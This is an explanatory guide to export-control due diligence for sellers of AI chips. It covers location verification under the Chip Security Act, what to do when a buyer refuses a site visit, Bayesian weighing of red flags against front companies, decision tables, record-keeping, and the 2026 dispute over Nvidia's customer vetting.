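A location check doesn't show who is using the chip. A customer in Shanghai can remotely use a server that never leaves Johor, though the remote-access rule of November 2026 may forbid this. Checking for remote use requires customer records.

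### The Chip Security Act and its critics

As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require some form of location verification on controlled chips before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, or that someone had tampered with it. The department would also study further security features. These terms may change in Congress, so a seller should check the bill's latest text and status before planning around them.

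One objection is privacy, since a cloud company's operating data could reveal how busy it is and when it is expanding, which competitors would like to know. Location verification needs much less data. A signed reply from the chip and the time the reply takes to arrive are enough to place the chip in a broad region. An independent firm could run the check and tell the seller only whether each chip passed.

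The security objection is more serious. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building secret access or a remote off switch into chips would create a weakness for hackers to exploit. He compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that had built-in government access and that researchers found to be flawed. There is also a commercial risk. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, citing American proposals for tracking, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for sale in China.

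Supporters reply that a chip can report its location without letting anyone read its data or turn it off. That seems right for the timing method, which mostly uses keys that recent chips already have. But the reporting software would need updates, and each update could give an attacker a way in. The bill as introduced also left the choice of technique to the Commerce Department, so the security risk depends heavily on what the department chose to require. A narrow check with published code would be much easier to defend than a general tracking system.

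### When a buyer refuses a visit

Many honest buyers will refuse an inspection as first proposed. A data center may serve banks, hospitals and government agencies whose contracts limit visitors. The buyer may be a tenant with no authority to let anyone in. A seller can learn more by asking which part of the visit is the problem and offering another way to confirm what that part would have shown.

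| Reason for refusing | How to check the reason | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Other tenants' confidentiality | Ask the landlord for its visitor rules | A visit to the buyer's own locked enclosure, with an escort and no photographs |
| Security clearance or nationality rules | Ask for the rule and the name of the office that applies it | An auditor who already has clearance |
| The buyer's own customer objects | Ask to see the contract clause, with prices removed | Tests before the customer's data arrives, or signed replies from the chips |
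| Trade secrets in the design of the cluster | Ask what a visitor would learn | An auditor who reports only serial numbers and test results |
| The hall is unfinished or unsafe | Call the builder or landlord | A later date, with no further deliveries until then |
| Nobody is available to host | Ask the data center whether its technicians can help | A live video call in which the inspector chooses the servers |

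Video is the weakest of these alternatives, because the person holding the camera controls the view. It is more useful if the data center's own technician holds the camera and the inspector gives the serial numbers during the call. Photographs that the buyer took earlier provide very little evidence.

An honest refusal usually applies to a particular person, room or date, and the buyer can point to the rule behind it. An evasive buyer tends to reject each alternative as well. It might cite confidentiality to turn down a visit, then reject a cleared auditor, then refuse to let the landlord confirm the power reading. Confidentiality is a plausible reason to refuse the visit, but not to withhold the power reading, which contains no customer data. Repeated delays deserve the same attention, especially if the buyer keeps asking for the next delivery.

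Pellworth Cloud, the invented Denver company, has installed its 48 B200 servers in Aurora when the seller asks to visit. Pellworth refuses because the hospital group that rents half of them does not allow outsiders near machines that hold patient records. The seller reads the contract clause and calls the hospital group's security office, which confirms the restriction.

Pellworth offers a visit to the other 24 servers and signed replies from the GPUs in all 48. The landlord reports that the hall is drawing 430 kilowatts, which is plausible for 48 servers that are busy but not at full load. All 384 GPUs respond to a server in Denver within 2 milliseconds, which places them within 300 kilometers of it. The seller tests a few of the 24 servers in person and agrees with Pellworth to repeat the remote check every month.

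## Weighing the signs and deciding whether to ship

Some red flags are much more serious than others, so a seller shouldn't merely count them. Suppose Pellworth Cloud, the invented Denver company, was founded in 2024 and so bought no accelerators before October 2022. It has a two-page website and a coworking office, and it turned down the seller's first request for a visit. Including its age, that makes five flags. A distributor founded in 1998 might raise only one: when the seller phones the hospital that the distributor named as the end user, nobody there knows about the order. The seller should be far more worried about the distributor than about Pellworth.

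### How much one sign should change the estimate

A sign's strength depends on how much more often fronts show it than honest buyers do. If 60 percent of fronts and 20 percent of honest buyers have a feature, it is three times as common among fronts, so its likelihood ratio is 3. A feature with a ratio of 1 does not help tell the two apart, however suspicious it looks, and one with a ratio below 1 counts in the buyer's favor.

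The checker starts from the base rate, which is the share of all new buyers that are fronts, and writes it as odds. If 1 new buyer in 100 is a front, the odds are 1 to 99. The checker then multiplies:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

A sign with a ratio of 3 makes the odds 3 to 99, or about a 3 percent chance that the buyer is a front. Suppose the checker also finds signs with ratios of 5 and 10. If the three signs are independent, meaning that having one makes the others no more likely among either fronts or honest buyers, the combined ratio is 3 × 5 × 10 = 150. The odds become 150 to 99, or a chance of about 60 percent.

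An engineer then tests the servers at the declared site and finds them all running. If fronts pass this check a tenth as often as honest buyers, its likelihood ratio is 0.1, and the chance that the buyer is a front falls to about 13 percent.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows.

| Share of new buyers that are fronts | After one sign (ratio 3) | After three signs (150) | After a sound installation check (15) |
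|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 60% | 13% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 89% | 44% |

The base rate of fronts probably varies a lot by type of buyer. Fronts must be rarer among universities than among unfamiliar resellers that want several hundred chips at once, so a seller shouldn't use one figure for both.

The ratio of 0.1 holds only if the buyer can't stage the inspection. If fronts could stage it, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, they might pass two-thirds as often as honest buyers. A pass would then lower the chance that the buyer is a front only from 60 percent to 50.

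### Signs with a common cause

A company that opened last year can't have bought chips in 2021 and has had little time to build a website. A checker who treats its age, purchase history and website as three separate signs is mostly counting its age three times.

Suppose 10,000 new buyers include 100 fronts, and 90 of the fronts and 2,970 of the 9,900 honest buyers are young companies. Suppose also that every young company has a thin website and no early purchases, while no older company shows either sign. Each of the three signs is then three times as common among fronts as among honest buyers. Multiplying the three ratios gives 27, which implies that a buyer with all three signs has about a 21 percent chance of being a front. But the same 90 fronts and 2,970 honest buyers show all three signs, so the true chance is about 3 percent, the same as for one sign alone.

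Most real signs overlap only partly. If 75 percent of young fronts and 50 percent of young honest companies have a thin website, a checker who already knows the company's age should multiply by 1.5 for the website, which raises the chance to just over 4 percent. The checker needs to ask how common each sign is among honest companies that already show the other signs. If no figures are available, a reasonable shortcut is to group the signs by cause and count only the strongest in each group.

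Two signs can also be stronger together than their separate ratios suggest if honest buyers rarely show both. For example, honest buyers that decline installation help usually have their own engineers. Suppose 20 percent of honest buyers decline help and 20 percent have no engineers, but only 1 percent fit both descriptions. Among fronts, suppose 60 percent decline help, 60 percent have no engineers and 50 percent fit both. If 1 percent of all buyers are fronts, multiplying the separate ratios gives 9 and about an 8 percent chance that a buyer with both signs is a front. But the combination is 50 times as common among fronts, so the chance is about 34 percent.

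The same caution applies to reassuring evidence. If a lease, a capacity letter and a set of photographs all came from one project manager at the data center, together they are little stronger as evidence than that manager's word.

### What anyone has measured

No published study appears to measure how often red-flag screening catches front companies buying chips or stops honest buyers. The nearest figures come from banks. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, reported in 2018 that a sample of 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of the reports.

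These figures suggest that most alerts get no follow-up, but they are not error rates for detecting shell companies. The alerts covered many kinds of suspected crime, a report without a follow-up may still have been correct, and nobody could count the criminals who set off no alert. *Global Shell Games* doesn't give those rates either, because it measured whether firms asked for identification, not whether they could recognize a front.

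Researchers can't use prosecuted cases to calculate how many fronts screening misses or how many false alarms it raises, because those cases leave out the fronts that nobody caught and the honest buyers who showed the same signs.

The prosecuted group is also small and unusual. In a joint statement on November 16, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. If agents find some fronts because of false shipping labels, such labels will be more common in court records than among fronts generally. Some suspected cases may never have reached prosecutors. According to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), a source alleged that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI.

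The research group Epoch AI has estimated the scale of smuggling from a database of allegations made in 2024 and 2025, adjusting for false or overstated claims and for missed cases. Before those adjustments, the allegations add up to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or produced itself. The database leaves out attempts known to have failed, so it would exclude an order like the one for the Thai buyer, though a study of screening would have to count stopping that order as a success.

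A seller can measure its false alarms fairly easily by counting how many of, say, 500 customers with confirmed installations raise each flag. Missed fronts are much harder to measure. If the seller fully checks 300 randomly chosen buyers that raised no flags and finds no fronts, up to about 1 percent of such buyers could still be fronts, at the 95 percent confidence level. A chip maker or BIS could get a better estimate by pooling many sellers' results.

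### From an estimate to a decision

The EAR gives no percentage at which suspicion becomes awareness of a "high probability". The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) calls decisions about how much to investigate "inherently subjective judgments". A 13 percent estimate therefore isn't enough to clear a sale. The seller still has to inquire into each suspicious fact. A successful site visit, for example, doesn't explain why a stranger is paying for the servers. The estimate is more useful for deciding which orders to examine first and which missing fact to pursue.

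Some findings don't need to be weighed. For example, a seller exporting controlled servers to a company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen needs a license even if the buyer is honest.

| Decision | When it fits | What the seller does next |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Independent evidence explains every flag, and no license rule applies | Ships, and sets a date for the next check |
| Ask | A flag has a plausible explanation that nobody has confirmed | Sends specific questions with a deadline |
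| Hold | An answer is late, contradictory or impossible to confirm | Stops all shipments to the buyer and takes no more of its money |
| Refuse | The buyer lied about something important or rejected every way to confirm it | Cancels the order and tells its resellers |
| Seek a license or advice | A rule requires a license, or a flag on an export remains unexplained | Gives BIS all the facts and waits |
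| Report | The evidence suggests an actual or attempted violation | Contacts BIS's enforcement office and preserves the evidence |

A seller may make several of these decisions about one order, such as holding it while asking questions, then refusing and reporting it. If the seller suspects a crime, it should speak to a lawyer or BIS before questioning the buyer further, since detailed questions could warn the people involved. Banks file suspicious activity reports, and US law forbids them to tell the customer they have done so.

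A seller that is unsure what the rules require can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The EAR calls for a reply within 30 days, but a seller shouldn't plan a delivery around that deadline. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. An opinion covers only the facts the seller supplies, so it can't establish that the buyer is telling the truth.

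A license application is little help to the seller in a domestic sale, because there is no export to describe. This limits the seller's options with Calder Ridge, the invented Houston company that wants 48 servers delivered in Texas. Calder Ridge's Shenzhen parent, missing data-center contract and puzzled engineer don't prove a crime. The seller could hold the order and give Calder Ridge two weeks to say who is funding the purchase and name a site whose operator will confirm the contract and the power. If it can't, the seller should refuse the order and send BIS what it has found.

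### Making a refusal stick

A company's refusal to sell has little effect if its distributors keep selling to the same buyer. Nvidia says it put Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, on its block list in the summer of 2025. But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found later imports worth $787 million. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (2026), which carries New York Times reporting, puts the total at more than $800 million within about eight months.

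Some of those chips may have left Nvidia before the block, because server makers and distributors hold stock. A chip maker can reduce this problem by sending its refusal to everyone who sells its products, naming the buyer's known affiliates, and requiring resellers to stop unfilled orders. It should then check import records for the buyer's name, as the reporters did.

### Evidence that resolves a flag

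The best evidence is easy for an honest buyer to get and hard for a front company to fake, so a utility's confirmation of the power supply is worth more than the buyer's signed promise.

The evidence also has to explain the particular fact that raised the flag. Audited accounts may show that a company can afford 200 servers, but they don't show where it will run them. If two sources disagree, the seller shouldn't assume the truth lies between them. For example, if the landlord reports 200 kilowatts and the buyer claims 750, the seller needs to see the contract.

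If the evidence covers only part of an order, the seller can clear that part and hold the rest.

### Who should decide

Salespeople who earn commission on volume shouldn't decide whether to clear a flag, because they lose money when they stop an order. They can still collect documents and arrange calls. A compliance officer whose pay doesn't depend on sales should make the decision, and anyone who overrules that officer should have to give written reasons. The salespeople's employer can also hold back part of their commission until an inspector confirms the installation, which gives them a reason to help with the check.

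This officer should also be able to bypass senior managers and take large or disputed orders directly to independent directors. In the Super Micro case, one of the people accused of trying to lift compliance holds was a senior vice president who sat on the board.

Nvidia changed its reporting lines for export compliance twice in November 2026. On November 17, *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026) reported that the national security and trade compliance teams would answer directly to Kress, with additional oversight from a new board committee. After Jensen Huang returned as chief executive, Nvidia announced the compliance officer who will report to him and the board. The company had originally intended the officer to report to a board committee, according to *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* (Bonifacic, 2026).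 Nvidia also created posts for a chief security officer and a vice president of global intelligence and national security, according to *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026).

A chief executive can stop a sale quickly, but is also responsible for revenue and may know important customers personally. According to The Business Times, an internal Nvidia schedule listed a July 2025 meeting between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chair. Nvidia says it had already blocked Megaspeed by then. Whether the two met is unknown. A compliance officer would need direct access to the board to handle such a case properly.

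### What to write down

The EAR generally requires companies to keep records of export transactions for five years. A useful record lets someone who never met the buyer see what the seller knew, what it asked and why it was satisfied. The entry for Pellworth's refusal of a visit might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flag | Buyer declined a site visit on April 14 |
| Question | Which servers are off limits, and under what rule? |
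| Evidence | Contract clause; call to the hospital group's security office on April 16 |
| Source of the phone number | Hospital group's public website |
| Decision | Clear, after in-person tests of several servers and signed replies from all 384 GPUs |
| Decided by | Compliance officer; no one disagreed |
| Next check | May 16, then monthly |

The compliance officer should write the entry on the day of the decision, because an explanation first written after a subpoena is much less convincing. Refused orders belong in the same system so that staff will recognize a buyer who returns under a different name.

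If the seller records a red flag but not how it was resolved, prosecutors may use the record to show that the seller knew about the problem and shipped anyway. Leaving the flag out of the file is worse, because it looks like an attempt to hide what the seller knew. The seller should hold the order until the flag is resolved.

### The dispute over how much sellers must check

In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's own checks became a political issue. Dent (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* on October 2 that US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence. The Business Times later reported that Nvidia had relatively few internal checks for vetting customers and tracking sales.

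Senators had been raising similar concerns for months. In a June press release from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said it was unclear whether the smuggling indictments had led Nvidia's board to examine the matter or the company to change how it vets customers. A letter to the Commerce Department on the committee's website argues that Nvidia's due-diligence duties "cannot be waived or outsourced". It adds that if Nvidia couldn't stop customers in Southeast Asia from diverting its chips, it could hardly enforce conditions on chips it ships directly to China.

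Huang answered questions from the same committee on December 3. He said he now believed that smugglers were getting computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but that the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. He testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would do so (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). When asked about the companies that rent computing power from cloud providers, he said "they're not my customers" and called identifying end users "a real problem". After the hearing, Nvidia said Huang had made clear that the company complied with the law. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

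Huang's statement about what Nvidia believed doesn't fully answer the legal question, because ignoring warning signs can also count as knowledge. Determining whether Nvidia ignored such signs in any particular sale would require its records.

He is partly right about the supply chain, because Nvidia often has no contract with the company that runs its chips. But Nvidia already requires documents on the end user for some products, and the chip maker's check in the Thai case worked two steps down the chain. A compliance specialist cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia's compliance changes came too late, interview guest says* (2026) likewise said companies can check end users even when supply chains are hard to trace.

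Commentators also disagree about whether the law already required Nvidia to know its buyers. Geraghty (2026), in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, argues that it did, while Huang's supporters claim it did not. Geraghty's view seems too broad as a description of every sale, because BIS's general guidance lets a seller rely on what the customer tells it when there are no red flags. It is much closer to the truth for sales where a red flag had appeared and for sales under the remote-access rule of November 2026.

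Some critics want Congress or BIS to go further. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, recommends stronger verification of intermediaries, enforced more consistently. An opinion piece in CyberScoop calls for due-diligence laws that would also cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

Powers and colleagues at CSIS and the University of Georgia worry more about the burden on companies and propose four steps to keep it manageable. Their concern has some basis. The Departments of Commerce and Justice say export-control penalties have risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration, and a company facing larger penalties with less guidance may turn away honest customers to be safe.

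The burden of checking a buyer depends largely on the size of the order. Suppose a full set of checks, including a site visit, costs $20,000. That is 0.2 percent of the price of a $10 million order, but 8 percent of the price of a single $250,000 server, which could wipe out a small reseller's profit.

Cheaper screening misses more fronts. Suppose a seller has 1,000 new buyers that each order $10 million of servers, and 10 of them are fronts. Full checks on everyone would cost $20 million. A $200 desk check on everyone, followed by full checks on the 150 most suspicious buyers, would cost $3.2 million. If the desk check misses two fronts that a full check would have caught, the seller saves $16.8 million and $20 million worth of servers go to the wrong users. The seller keeps the savings and the revenue from those two sales, while the public bears most of the harm, so sellers left to themselves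 will probably check too little.

The case for full checks on large orders is strong, even if the checks cost several times this estimate. For single servers, a desk check and a call to the end user are more proportionate, provided the seller adds up orders from linked buyers. Otherwise, a front could avoid the full checks by ordering one server at a time.
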